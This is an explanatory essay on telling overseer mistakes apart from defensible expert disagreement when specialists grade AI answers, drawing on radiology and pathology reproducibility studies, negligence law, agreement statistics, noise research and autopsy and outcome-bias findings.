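# Telling overseer error apart from legitimate expert disagreement in AI oversight

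## Two reasons experts disagree: mistakes and defensible differences

Companies that build AI systems rely on overseers, people whose judgement is used to train, score or check those systems. For medical, legal and scientific questions, the overseers are increasingly specialists, and specialists often give different answers about the same case. Some of these differences are mistakes, which should be corrected. Others are differences that competent people can defend, and correcting them would hide real disagreement. The two kinds look the same if you have only the overseers' grades.

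In an invented example, a user tells a chatbot about chest tightness that came on after dinner and eased with an antacid. The chatbot replies that acid reflux is the likely cause, and that the user should go to an emergency department if the pain comes back or spreads. Three physicians grade the reply against one written requirement, "gives adequate advice to seek emergency care". Two mark the requirement as not met because they think the chatbot should have told the user to go straight away. The third marks it as met.

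A difference between judgements of the same case, whatever the reason, is called discordance. Several things could explain the third physician's mark.

- She slipped. It was her fortieth reply of the afternoon, and she misread "if the pain comes back" or clicked the wrong box.
- She has a lasting misconception. She believes that relief from an antacid rules out a heart problem, which it does not, and she would give the same mark tomorrow.
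- She lacked information. The user had mentioned pain in the jaw three messages earlier, and her screen showed only the last exchange.
- The criterion was unclear. She took "adequate" to mean that the reply mentions emergency care and says when to seek it. Her colleagues took it to mean "go now".
- She tolerates risk differently. She knows that a few such users are having heart attacks, and she also counts the needless tests and crowded emergency departments that come from sending everyone in.

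The slip and the misconception are overseer errors: judgements that are wrong by the standard the overseer was asked to apply, or that she would accept as wrong on reflection. The difference over risk is a candidate for legitimate disagreement, in which a competent expert with the same evidence could defend each judgement. (The two colleagues may also be the ones who slipped. A 2–1 split does not settle that.)

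The missing message and the unclear criterion don't fit well into either category. Her mark may be sound for the conversation she saw, or for the question she thought she was answering. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) borrow a useful distinction from the philosopher Luciana Garbayo. Verbal disagreement comes from experts using terms differently, while legitimate disagreement persists even when they have the same evidence. They add another cause, the way the data appear on screen. When they watched three sleep technologists argue over recordings, changing the display settings was sometimes enough to end the argument.

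### How a physician's mark reaches the model

Expert feedback means labels, ratings or comparisons by specialists that developers use to train or evaluate a model. In training, an overseer reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, or rates a single answer on a scale. Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements and score new answers. Finally, they adjust the original model so that its answers earn higher scores. At that stage, the reward model scores a vast number of answers that no expert will read.

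For comparisons, a common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns scores into the probability that an overseer prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the reward model's score. Suppose two out of three physicians prefer A. If the engineers keep all three votes, the best-fitting gap in r between A and the alternative is ln 2, about 0.69, which reproduces the two-thirds split. If they keep only the majority's verdict, A has won every time, and fitting widens the gap as far as the rest of the data allow, just as it would after a unanimous vote. The second practice is common. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, find that major public preference datasets either used a single annotator or merged several annotators' answers into one consensus label. Keeping all the votes preserves the dissent only partly, since A still has the higher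 score and optimisation still moves the model towards A.

Disagreement affects evaluation more directly. Developers write rubric criteria, give each one points, and have a grader mark whether an AI answer meets them. If the emergency-care criterion is worth 8 of the 20 available points, the chatbot's score on the chest-pain question changes by 40 percentage points depending on whose mark the developers accept.

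So the developers can make two kinds of error. The first is to train on a mistake, which spreads it. A physician who wrongly trusts the antacid test endangers her own patients, but a reward model trained on the same mistake affects everyone who asks that chatbot about chest pain. The developers can also overrule a defensible view. The model then learns that medicine has a single correct attitude to risk, when that attitude was only the majority view among the three people who happened to be grading.

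Outvoting a dissenter works well for removing mistakes, but it shouldn't be used to settle considered differences. Xu and colleagues distinguish the two by the reason for the label. Sloppiness, misunderstood instructions and faulty interfaces produce annotation errors, which better training and clearer guidelines can reduce. Genuine ambiguity and subjectivity produce what they call human label variation, which they think developers should keep. This distinction is sensible, but labels don't come with reasons, and Xu and colleagues concede that telling the two apart remains a practical challenge.

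### Error and discrepancy in radiology

Doctors have faced this problem for much longer, and radiologists more than most, because a scan stays on file and anyone can reread it. In *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, Brady (2016) notes that the word "error" implies that nobody could dispute the correct answer and that the radiologist should have reached it. Many supposed errors are instead reasonable differences between conscientious practitioners, for which Brady prefers the word "discrepancy".

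Hospitals need a definition they can apply, though, and the commonly accepted one is that an interpretive error is a reading that deviates substantially from the consensus of one's peers. Brady calls this loose, and the chest-pain case shows why. If seven more physicians were asked and most sided with the two who marked the criterion as not met, the third physician would be in error by this definition, whatever her reasons were. A lone reader who was right when the consensus was mistaken would also be recorded as having made an error.

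Peers also judge differently once they know the outcome. Brady cites a 1993 study by Harvey and colleagues of earlier mammograms from patients later diagnosed with breast cancer. Reviewers identified evidence of cancer in 41% of cases when they reread the films blind and in 75% when they knew about the later findings, so much of what "should have been seen" was visible only with hindsight.

Radiologists don't all use these words as Brady does. *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* defines error much more strictly, as a reading that all experts in the field agree has no acceptable defence. By that definition, the third physician made no error if even one expert finds the judgment defensible. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* uses "discrepancy" for any disagreement between readings, and "error" only for a reading that is incorrect against a reference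 standard, which is whatever the study treats as the correct answer. The same pair of reports could therefore count as an error in one study and a discrepancy in another. This alone is reason to be careful when comparing error rates from different papers.

### The National Academies' definition

The US National Academies advise the American government on science and medicine. Their report *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) bases its definition of diagnostic error on the patient rather than on the judgment of peers. An error has happened when nobody reaches an accurate and timely explanation of what is wrong with the patient, or when nobody tells the patient.

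This definition depends on the outcome and, unlike earlier ones, does not require a fault in the process. Schiff and colleagues required a mistake or failure somewhere in the diagnostic work. Singh required a missed opportunity, something a clinician could have done differently at the time to reach the right diagnosis sooner. Under the committee's definition, clinicians who follow every guideline and still cannot explain a patient's illness may, from the patient's side, have made a diagnostic error. But if a radiologist overlooks something on a chest X-ray and the family doctor catches it in time for the patient to get the right explanation, the committee counts the episode as a near miss rather than a diagnostic error.

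Under this approach, even a unanimous panel can be wrong, which is its great merit. But applying it requires knowing the patient's true condition, and often nobody does. The committee also reasonably declined to say how fast a "timely" diagnosis must be, because that varies from minutes to months depending on the disease. *Defining Diagnostic Error*, a review by Giardina, Hunte and colleagues of how researchers have applied the definition, still describes the standards for accurate and timely diagnosis as ill-defined.

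It is also hard to apply to grading advice. If the chest-pain user turned out to be having a heart attack, we would know the diagnosis but not whether the chatbot's advice was adequate given what the user had typed. Any policy short of sending everyone to hospital will miss somebody, so a single outcome, whether good or bad, is only weak evidence about whether the third physician's mark was right.

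### Bolam and Bolitho

English negligence law has an explicit rule for tolerating disagreement between experts. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he has followed "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", even if other doctors disagree. Liddell, Skopek and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiating Negligent Standards of Care in Diagnosis*, find two principles in this instruction. The first compares the doctor with an ordinary person who has the same special skill. The second, which is more generous to the doctor, requires only that he meet a norm that some members of the profession accept, and the judge may not choose between the competing views. Australian courts keep the first principle and reject the second, so the same disagreement can be decided differently there.

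The UK Supreme Court confirmed in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) that Bolam is still the law on diagnosis and treatment. Neil McCulloch, aged 39, was in hospital with chest pain and suspected inflammation around the heart. A cardiologist did not offer him anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, because he had no pain when she saw him and no clear diagnosis. He went home and died the next day. According to the court's summary of the expert evidence, some doctors would have prescribed the drugs, but a responsible body of medical opinion supported the cardiologist. The court held that she had not been negligent.

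A whole group of doctors can share a bad habit. The House of Lords, then the highest UK court, dealt with this problem in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998) sets out the facts. Patrick Bolitho, two years old, was in hospital with breathing difficulties. Nurses twice called the registrar, a senior trainee doctor, and she did not come. His airway then failed, his heart stopped, and he suffered severe brain damage and later died. The health authority admitted that she should have attended or sent a deputy. The court still had to decide whether a competent doctor at the bedside could have chosen not to intubate him (put a tube into his airway). Five experts for the family said that any competent doctor would have intubated after the second episode. Three for the defence said that the symptoms did not fit a child gradually going into respiratory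 failure.

The trial judge had some sympathy for the argument that intubation was the safe course, but he thought it was not his place to choose between distinguished and truthful experts, and the family lost. The Lords upheld his decision but held that a judge must be satisfied that the experts have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. In rare cases, a judge may reject an opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis. The three experts' view met this standard, partly because intubation meant anaesthetising and ventilating a small child, which carried its own risks.

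In *Hucks v Cole* (1968), a doctor had withheld penicillin from a patient although he knew that her septic skin carried organisms that could cause blood poisoning. Several distinguished doctors testified that they would have done the same. The court still found him negligent because the danger was grave, the precaution was cheap and easy, and the reasons for omitting it were unsound. Together, the two cases show that the quality of the experts' reasons matters much more than the number of experts on each side.

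Critics think the bar is far too low. *The Bolam Test Lives On* argues that the judge in Bolitho could have found for the family without playing doctor, because he would have been relying on five medical experts whose logic he found better. The rule also doesn't tell a developer whether an expert is mistaken. As *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* points out, the law penalises the failure to make a reasonable choice, and a wrong choice can be reasonable. A Bolam defence can therefore protect a mistaken opinion if enough respectable people hold it for coherent reasons.

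Some judges doubt that the Bolam rule should apply in every kind of case. In *Brady v Southend University Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* (2020), a dispute over two CT scans (the Brady here is a patient, not the radiologist), the High Court quoted Mr Justice Kerr's reasoning in an earlier misdiagnosis case, *Muller v King's College Hospital*. Kerr wrote that opposed experts may in a sense both be right when doctors weigh treatments, but that they "cannot both be right" in a "pure diagnosis" case, where the only issue is what a slide or scan shows. Binding precedent stopped Kerr from dropping Bolam altogether, but it does allow the judge to decide first, as a matter of fact, what was on the slide, and then to ask whether a reasonably careful reader could have missed it or treated it as normal.

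Liddell and colleagues consider the distinction between pure diagnosis and treatment misguided, and a case they discuss shows how it can fail. In *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority*, two doctors thought their patient probably had tuberculosis but might have Hodgkin's disease, which was fatal unless treated early. They operated to find out, and the operation damaged a vocal cord. The patient turned out to have tuberculosis. The decision to operate was diagnostic, but it involved weighing risks and benefits, and the Lords applied Bolam to it.

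Separating fact from judgement is still useful for grading AI answers, because a single grade can depend on both. If two physicians disagree about whether the chatbot told the user to go to the hospital now or only if the pain came back, one of them has misread the answer. Deciding whether the conditional advice was adequate requires weighing missed heart attacks against needless hospital visits, and physicians who disagree about that may both have reasonable views.

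### Measuring agreement

Nobody can hold a hearing over each of ten thousand grades, so researchers usually begin by counting. The simplest count is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which two raters give the same answer. It flatters raters when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two physicians each grade the same 100 chatbot replies, with these invented results:

| | B: adequate | B: inadequate | Total |
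|---|---|---|---|
| A: adequate | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| A: inadequate | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 92 replies out of 100, which sounds excellent. But two people who each said "adequate" 94% of the time at random would agree nearly as often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the table, p_e = 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887, so κ = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. If the physicians had split the replies evenly, with 46 in each agreeing cell and 4 in each disagreeing cell, agreement would still be 92%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.84.

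The low kappa reflects real disagreement about which replies are inadequate. The physicians agreed that 2 replies were inadequate and split on another 8. Those 10 replies matter most for a chatbot that answers questions about chest pain. But a reader who sees only "κ = 0.29" could easily conclude, wrongly, that the physicians disagree about most replies. It makes sense to report both numbers, and preferably the table too. Kappa would also be the same whether the eight split replies came from slips or from a consistent difference in risk tolerance.

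Studies of experts often use two related statistics. The intraclass correlation, which applies to numerical ratings, is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from real differences between the cases rather than from the raters or leftover noise. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers favour it when they have more than two raters, missing data, or ranks and numbers as well as categories.

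## Reading the same case twice: what repeat studies show

Suppose the third physician in the chest-pain example sees the same conversation again six months later, having forgotten it, and this time marks the emergency-care criterion as not met. A settled view about acceptable risk is a poor explanation for the change, because it would have produced the same mark both times. She probably made a mistake on one of the two occasions, or she finds the reply so borderline that she could go either way.

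If she gives the same mark again, we learn less, because either a considered view about risk or her mistaken belief about antacids could lead her to repeat it. Self-agreement, which is how often one expert gives the same answer to the same case on two occasions, can therefore help measure momentary error but can't detect a mistake the expert makes every time.

### Estimating the slip rate

The arithmetic is simplest for yes/no labels. Assume that an expert has a settled answer to every case, and that she accidentally gives the opposite label with probability e. Her two readings match if she slips neither time or both times:

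self-agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

An expert who agrees with herself on 82% of cases has a slip rate of 10%, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Two experts who each have that slip rate and share the same settled answers would also agree on 82% of cases. If they agree on only 70%, the 12-point gap comes from stable differences rather than slips. These differences could be biases, misconceptions or legitimate disagreements.

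The experts' settled answers actually differ on more than 12% of cases, because slips can hide a difference as well as create one. If one expert means to say yes and the other no, a single slip makes their labels match. With s for self-agreement and d for the share of cases on which the settled answers differ:

agreement between experts = (1 − d) × s + d × (1 − s)

If s is 0.82 and agreement is 0.70, d is about 19%. If neither expert ever slipped, they would still disagree on about 19 cases in every 100, down from 30.

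The calculation assumes that the experts slip equally often, that their slips are independent, and that nobody remembers the first reading. Memory makes people look more consistent than they are, which is why in good studies the readings are months apart. Slips also may not be independent. If a confusing screen leads an expert to make the same mistake both times, the calculation counts that mistake as her settled view.

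Unequal slip rates can make two experts agree with each other less often than they agree with themselves on average, even when no stable difference exists between them. If one expert never slips and another slips 20% of the time, their self-agreement is 100% and 68%, an average of 84%, but they agree with each other on 80% of cases. Small samples also make slip rates hard to estimate precisely. If an expert rereads 100 cases and matches herself on 82, the 95% confidence interval for her slip rate runs from roughly 6% to 15%.

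### Breast biopsies

Pathologists have tested both kinds of agreement on the same slides. B-Path, an American project that published its main results in 2015, had 115 pathologists from eight states each read 60 breast biopsies, one slide per case. The pathologists sorted the biopsies into four categories: benign, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer.

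*Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* (Oster, Carney and colleagues, 2013) describes how the project chose its cases and its reference standard. The researchers sampled biopsies from registries in Vermont and New Hampshire, deliberately including more atypia and DCIS than a pathologist would normally see. Three internationally recognised breast pathologists read every case independently, then discussed the cases on which they differed until they agreed. Before the discussions, all three had agreed on 75% of the 240 cases in the final test.

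The participants matched the panel's diagnosis in 75.3% of their 6,900 readings, but in only 48% of readings of atypia cases. In a later study from the project, 49 pathologists read the same 60 slides twice, at least nine months apart. The table compares the results.

| Diagnosis | Matched the panel | Matched own earlier reading | Matched another pathologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 92% | 89% |
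| DCIS | 84% | 84% | 79% |
| Atypia | 48% | 53% | 43% |
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 84% | 77% |

The comparison behind the yes/no formula also works for four categories, though the formula itself doesn't. If slips were the only cause of discordance, the last two columns would be about the same, and they are surprisingly close. For atypia, pathologists contradicted their own earlier reading 47% of the time and a colleague's 57% of the time. In the other three categories, they contradicted themselves at least about 70% as often as they contradicted a colleague. So most of this discordance can arise without two people holding different views. The remaining gap, 10 points for atypia, suggests that pathologists also have stable differences.

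The 75.3% figure measures agreement with the panel's consensus, so it doesn't show that a quarter of breast diagnoses are wrong. The panel was a reference standard, not a gold standard, which would settle the answer independently of anyone's reading. Its members' own first readings matched their eventual consensus on only 80% of the atypia cases. The researchers also acknowledged that they had no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes any better than the participants' did. The participants also worked under artificial limits, with one slide per case and no chance to order extra stains or ask a colleague.

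Critics focused on the mix of cases. G2 Intelligence, a trade publication, reported that experts had noted more DCIS and atypia in the test than in ordinary practice. The researchers responded by recalculating their results for the mix of biopsies that American women have. They estimated that the panel would confirm 92.3% of diagnoses made from a single slide, according to The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides*.

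The critics were right about the headline figure, but the recalculation made agreement on atypia look worse. The panel would downgrade 53.6% of atypia diagnoses and upgrade another 8.6%, which leaves about 38% confirmed. The 48% in the table is the chance that a pathologist says "atypia" when the panel does, while the 38% is the chance that the panel agrees once a pathologist has said "atypia". Benign biopsies are so common in practice that mislabeling even a modest share of them as atypia produces many doubtful diagnoses. A single agreement rate for graders of AI answers has the same problem, because it depends heavily on how many borderline answers are in the sample.

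Carelessness is probably not the main reason for the inconsistency over atypia. An editorial published with the 2015 results, quoted in the trade magazine CLP, describes breast pathology as "a biological continuum from normal to invasive cancer", which doctors have to divide into categories to choose a treatment. A pathologist who thinks a slide lies almost on the line between benign and atypia can reasonably tick either box, and may tick a different one next year. It is a little unfair to count one of the two readings as an error, because she had to choose a single category when she was unsure.

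The participants often knew when their readings were doubtful. They matched the panel on 79% of the readings in which they felt confident and 60% of those in which they did not. A confidence rating takes little effort to collect and preserves some of the information that a forced choice discards.

### Skin biopsies

A sister project, M-Path, repeated the exercise with melanocytic lesions, growths that range from ordinary moles to melanoma. Pathologists from ten states read the same glass slides twice, at least eight months apart. According to *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging*, they chose from more than 50 diagnostic terms, which the researchers then grouped into five classes, so the task was harder than giving a yes/no label. This test, too, included many difficult cases. Only 25 of the 240 biopsies belonged to the mildest class, according to *Robust ROI Detection in Whole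 Slide Images Guided by Pathologists' Viewing Patterns* (Ghezloo, Chang and colleagues, 2024).

Vogt, in *Certain Melanomas Are Often Misdiagnosed*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that diagnoses ranging from moderately abnormal moles to early invasive melanoma were "neither reproducible nor accurate". Accuracy was measured against another three-person panel, so that finding has the same weakness as in the breast study, but the finding on reproducibility doesn't depend on the panel. Pathologists are most consistent at the two ends of the range, as *Molecular Biomarkers for Melanoma Screening, Diagnosis and Prognosis* also notes. This fits the idea of a continuum divided into categories.

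More experience does not remove the problem. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, asked eight specialists, with a median of 34 years' experience, to read 792 suspicious lesions. German hospitals had collected the lesions consecutively, so nobody had chosen them for difficulty. All eight specialists agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, but on only 10 of the 73 whose final label was non-invasive melanoma.

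The specialists also differed in how often they gave each diagnosis. Given the same set of lesions, one diagnosed non-invasive melanoma in 4.7% and another in 18.6%. Random slips are unlikely to produce a fourfold difference over 792 slides, so the specialists were probably using different thresholds for the diagnosis.

Where the specialists drew the line between invasive and non-invasive lesions affected the final labels, which the researchers released partly for training AI. In 72 cases no diagnosis had a majority, so the decision went to the most experienced specialist, who had called more lesions invasive, and fewer non-invasive, than anyone else on the panel. An AI system trained on the dataset would therefore learn one expert's threshold as the correct answer for the hardest cases.

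### Psychiatric interviews

Agreement figures from psychiatry are much lower, but they measure something different. Before the fifth edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-5), American psychiatry's standard manual, was published, researchers tested its draft criteria at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, in their usual way and without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports a kappa of 0.28 for major depression in adults, ranging from 0.13 to 0.42 across sites. The kappa for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) was much higher, at 0.67.

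No clinician judged the same patient twice in the DSM-5 field trials, so they don't measure self-agreement as the pathology studies do, although people often call both designs test-retest. The evidence could also change between interviews, unlike a glass slide reread after nine months, because a patient may feel better the following week or mention something she left out the first time. David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, offered this as part of the explanation for the results, telling Psychiatric News (2012) that symptoms of depression and anxiety can fluctuate over several weeks.

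Earlier trials had partly avoided this difficulty. For the third edition, two clinicians rated the same interview for a third of the patients. Many reliability tests for the fourth edition used videotaped interviews, with carefully selected patients and highly trained clinicians. The DSM-5 researchers wanted conditions closer to an ordinary clinic, so they expected lower agreement. Their figure is a better guide to how often two psychiatrists would agree if a patient saw both, but it can't show how much of the disagreement came from the psychiatrists.

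The researchers suggest another cause, which involves unclear instructions more than mistakes. Many patients had symptoms of several disorders at once. One clinician might record PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol problems, while a colleague attributed all the symptoms to PTSD. They would agree about PTSD and disagree about the rest, even if they had noticed the same symptoms. At the Houston site, kappa was 0.69 for PTSD and 0.25 for depression.

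Even so, the result is not acceptable. An editorial in the same journal, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, calls the questionable reliability of major depression "obviously a problem" and says the fourth edition had it too. To find out how much of the disagreement comes from momentary error, researchers would have to show each clinician the same recorded interview twice.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

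In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein give names to the different ways in which professional judgements vary. Level noise is variation in overall strictness, such as the specialists' different rates of diagnosing non-invasive melanoma. Stable pattern noise, often shortened to pattern noise, is one person's lasting tendency to judge particular cases differently from colleagues. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgement from one time to another. (The book counts occasion noise as a part of pattern noise, but the two have different causes and are easier to understand apart.)

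For a numerical grade, the breakdown looks like this:

grade = average for the case + rater's level + rater's pattern on that case + effect of the occasion

Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, give an example that also involves chest pain. A doctor who once missed an important diagnosis in a farmer now sends every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. This habit is stable pattern noise. If the same doctor is running late at the end of a clinic and tells a patient that the pain is only a muscle strain, that is occasion noise.

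Researchers can measure level noise by having several people each judge the same large set of cases once, then comparing their averages. To separate pattern noise from occasion noise, they must have the same people judge the same cases again, because a single reading per person mixes the two.

Separating the three kinds of noise matters because they differ in how likely they are to contain legitimate disagreement. Occasion noise contains very little, except in borderline cases. Level noise may reflect a defensible attitude to risk or a bad habit. Pattern noise is the hardest to interpret. The farmer's doctor is overreacting to one memorable patient, but a doctor who had learned that farmers in her area tend to play down their symptoms might behave the same way with good reason.

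Dlugos and colleagues searched for evidence of all three kinds in medicine and included 14 studies, of which 8 showed level noise, 5 stable pattern noise and 3 occasion noise. These counts are weak evidence of how common each kind is. The team searched one database for the words "noise" or "random variability", and their 14 studies include neither of the American pathology projects. None of the 14 discussed noise directly, so two of the reviewers assigned the categories themselves, and some of their choices are debatable. For instance, in a study of critical care, some physicians ordered many interventions and others few, whatever the case. The reviewers classed this as stable pattern noise, although it is level noise by the review's own definitions.

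Rutkow's 1982 study is the most useful of the 14 here. In it, surgeons judged the same 19 test cases twice. In 8 of the cases, between 20% and 29% of the answers changed, and in one case more than 40% did. If the question is whether to operate, a 25% reversal rate implies a slip rate of about 15%. Some surgeons may have changed their minds for good reasons, such as new research, and this calculation would count those changes as slips too.

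The surgeons also disagreed with one another. More than 90% of them gave the same answer on only 5 of the 19 cases, and in a typical case 70% to 79% did. When three-quarters of surgeons favour one option, two chosen at random will agree only 62.5% of the time, whereas a surgeon who reverses a quarter of her answers agrees with herself 75% of the time. This comparison is rough, because the typical case for reversals may not be the typical case for disagreement. Like the breast biopsy results, though, it suggests a lot of momentary inconsistency and some stable difference between surgeons.

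The same test would work for physicians who grade chatbots, and it would require little more than adding some old conversations to their queue a few months later. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) names this test as the highest priority for future research, because no physician graded the same case twice in HealthBench, a large collection of doctors' grades of AI health answers.

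## Checking judgements against what later proved true

A physician who believes that relief from an antacid rules out heart trouble will give the same wrong grade every time, so asking her twice won't expose the mistake. Exposing it takes evidence that doesn't come from the graders. In medicine, an autopsy or the later course of an illness can sometimes show what was wrong with the patient.

### Autopsies

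*Autopsy Revelation* (Shojania, 2004) describes a 45-year-old man who came to an emergency department with sudden abdominal pain. Doctors had attributed similar pain the year before to a kidney stone. A painkiller helped and his blood tests were normal, but he forgot his instructions and flushed away his urine sample. The doctor diagnosed kidney stone pain and sent him home. His mother found him dead the next morning, and the autopsy showed a perforated stomach ulcer.

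The diagnosis was wrong, but it is harder to say whether it was unreasonable. Shojania thinks the doctor almost certainly settled on a first impression too early, since kidney stones don't usually make the upper abdomen tender. This may be right, but Shojania already knew about the ulcer. The essay notes that doctors get about 70–80% of diagnoses right from the patient's history and a physical examination. It accepts that a missed diagnosis is not necessarily an error, because the illness may have looked unusual or been impossible to detect while the patient was alive.

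Nobody knows exactly how often autopsies would reveal such surprises, because pathologists examine so few of the dead. In the United States, the autopsy rate for non-forensic deaths fell from 40–50% to below 6% within a generation. Doctors often argue that they send only the puzzling cases, which would make the error rate look worse than it is. Shojania and three colleagues tested this in a 2003 systematic review, using the share of deaths that went to autopsy to measure how selective doctors had been. They estimated that autopsies in a modern American hospital would reveal a major error, meaning a mistake about the main diagnosis or the immediate cause of death, in 8% of cases if the hospital examined everyone who died and in 23% if it examined very few.

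These figures suggest that doctors are not very good at choosing which deaths to autopsy. Suppose that 8% of deaths involve a major undetected error and a hospital performs autopsies on 5% of its dead. Every autopsy would find an error if the doctors could pick out those cases perfectly, and 8% would if they chose at random. The estimate of 23% is much closer to random choice, and the prospective studies that Shojania cites found that doctors had little or no ability to predict which autopsies would surprise them. Still, selection can almost triple the apparent error rate, which matters when quoting a single figure.

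Newer studies have the same difficulty. *Comparison of antemortem clinical diagnosis and post-mortem findings* (2021), which covers intensive care patients at a hospital with an autopsy rate of 53.3%, reports class I errors, those that might have led to the patient's death, in only 2.3% of cases. In South Africa, where autopsies are rare, *Major discrepancy between clinical and autopsy diagnosis* (2026) reports major discrepancies in 51 of 267 records, or 19.1%. About 88% of these were class I, or about 17% of all records. The sevenfold difference in class I rates could come from the quality of care, the choice of patients, or how strictly the researchers applied the category. Families also affect which patients are autopsied. German hospitals need consent from the patient or relatives, according to *Discrepancies between clinical diagnosis and hospital autopsy* (2021), and the German autopsy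 rate fell from almost 60% in the 1960s to about 10% in the early 2000s.

### Looking again at earlier mammograms

Breast screening programmes can check their work while the patient is alive. When a woman develops cancer after a normal screening result, radiologists review her earlier mammogram. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* sorts these mammograms into three categories. The earlier result was a true negative if the cancer was not visible, and a false negative if the radiologist missed or misinterpreted it. The category between these is "minimal signs", which reviewers can see in retrospect but which were too subtle to count as missed.

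Up to half of breast cancers leave something visible on an earlier mammogram, according to *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*, though this includes marks that look benign. The paper distinguishes cancers the radiologist didn't notice from those she noticed but judged not suspicious enough to follow up. Failing to notice an obvious tumour is a mistake, but leaving a faint mark alone may be defensible, since recalling every woman who has one would frighten many healthy people.

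In *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* (2024), five radiologists reread 110 negative screening examinations of women who later turned out to have cancer. On the first, blinded reading, all five scored 53 of the examinations as normal. So for nearly half of these women, the later cancer is little evidence that the original radiologist misread the examination. The five radiologists discussed the other 57 examinations using the later images and pathology results, and decided together which cancers had been obvious.

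These reviewers first read the earlier mammogram without seeing the later one, to avoid hindsight bias. In the 1993 study that Brady cites, hindsight nearly doubled the share of cancers that reviewers spotted on mammograms. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* describes a pilot study in which reviewers also called more of the earlier mammograms positive when they knew that a cancer had followed. Dutch reviewers also start without the later mammogram, according to *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis in women* (2025).

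Follow-up has a selection problem, because usually only positive judgements lead to tests. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about chest pain and 20 of them are having heart attacks. The chatbot sends 300 people to hospital, including 15 of the 20. A developer who looks only at those 300 people's hospital records will find 15 heart attacks. The five the chatbot missed are not in those records, so its detection rate appears to be 100% when it is actually 75%.

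### Judging identical care by its outcome

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, measured how much a bad outcome affects reviewers. They took 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm under anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each, changing only the severity of the injury. If the real injury was temporary, they made it permanent, and vice versa. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists, who didn't know the purpose of the study and saw only one version of each case, to rate the care.

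When the injury changed from temporary to permanent, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. The opposite change raised it by 28 points. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

People judge decisions by their outcomes even when the outcome gives them no new information about the decision. A reviewer might argue that a permanent injury does give such information, because it is a clue that the care was worse than the summary suggests. Baron and Hershey (1988) excluded this argument when they asked people to rate medical decisions and gambles, by making sure participants understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. Participants still rated the thinking behind a decision as better when it turned out well, although those who were asked said that the outcome shouldn't count.

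Knowing the outcome may also make reviewers look more reliable. Cooper (1992), in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, reports a talk in which Frederick Cheney, one of the three researchers behind the anaesthesia experiment, described a related study. Pairs of reviewers read the same claims files and agreed only slightly about the quality of care when the injury was temporary. Their agreement was fair to good when the injury was permanent, but this could be because both reviewers were readier to find fault, so the higher agreement does not show that their judgements were more accurate.

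PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, rightly advises against telling reviewers the outcome, but reviewers who receive only cases that ended badly will soon guess it. To prevent this, screening researchers often mix the mammograms of women who later had cancer with normal ones, and an AI developer could mix conversations that ended badly with ordinary ones. Otherwise, physicians will probably judge a chatbot's advice to a patient who later had a heart attack more harshly than they would have before the heart attack.

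### How well reviewers agree about errors

Reviewers who all know that a patient died still disagree about whether the death was preventable. In *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001), Hayward and Hofer had physicians review 111 deaths at American veterans' hospitals, some of them several times. The reviewers' ratings implied that 6% of the patients would have survived with the best possible care. The figure fell to 0.5% after Hayward and Hofer adjusted for disagreement between reviewers and counted only patients who would have lived another three months in reasonable condition.

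Leape (2001), in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?*, objects that the patients were elderly veterans from only seven hospitals, that the 0.5% comes from about seven people, and that by then many physicians wanted the number of fatal errors to be low. Leape also had a stake in the dispute, having worked on the earlier study that produced a high estimate. The objections to the sample are fair, and the 0.5% is a poor basis for a national figure.

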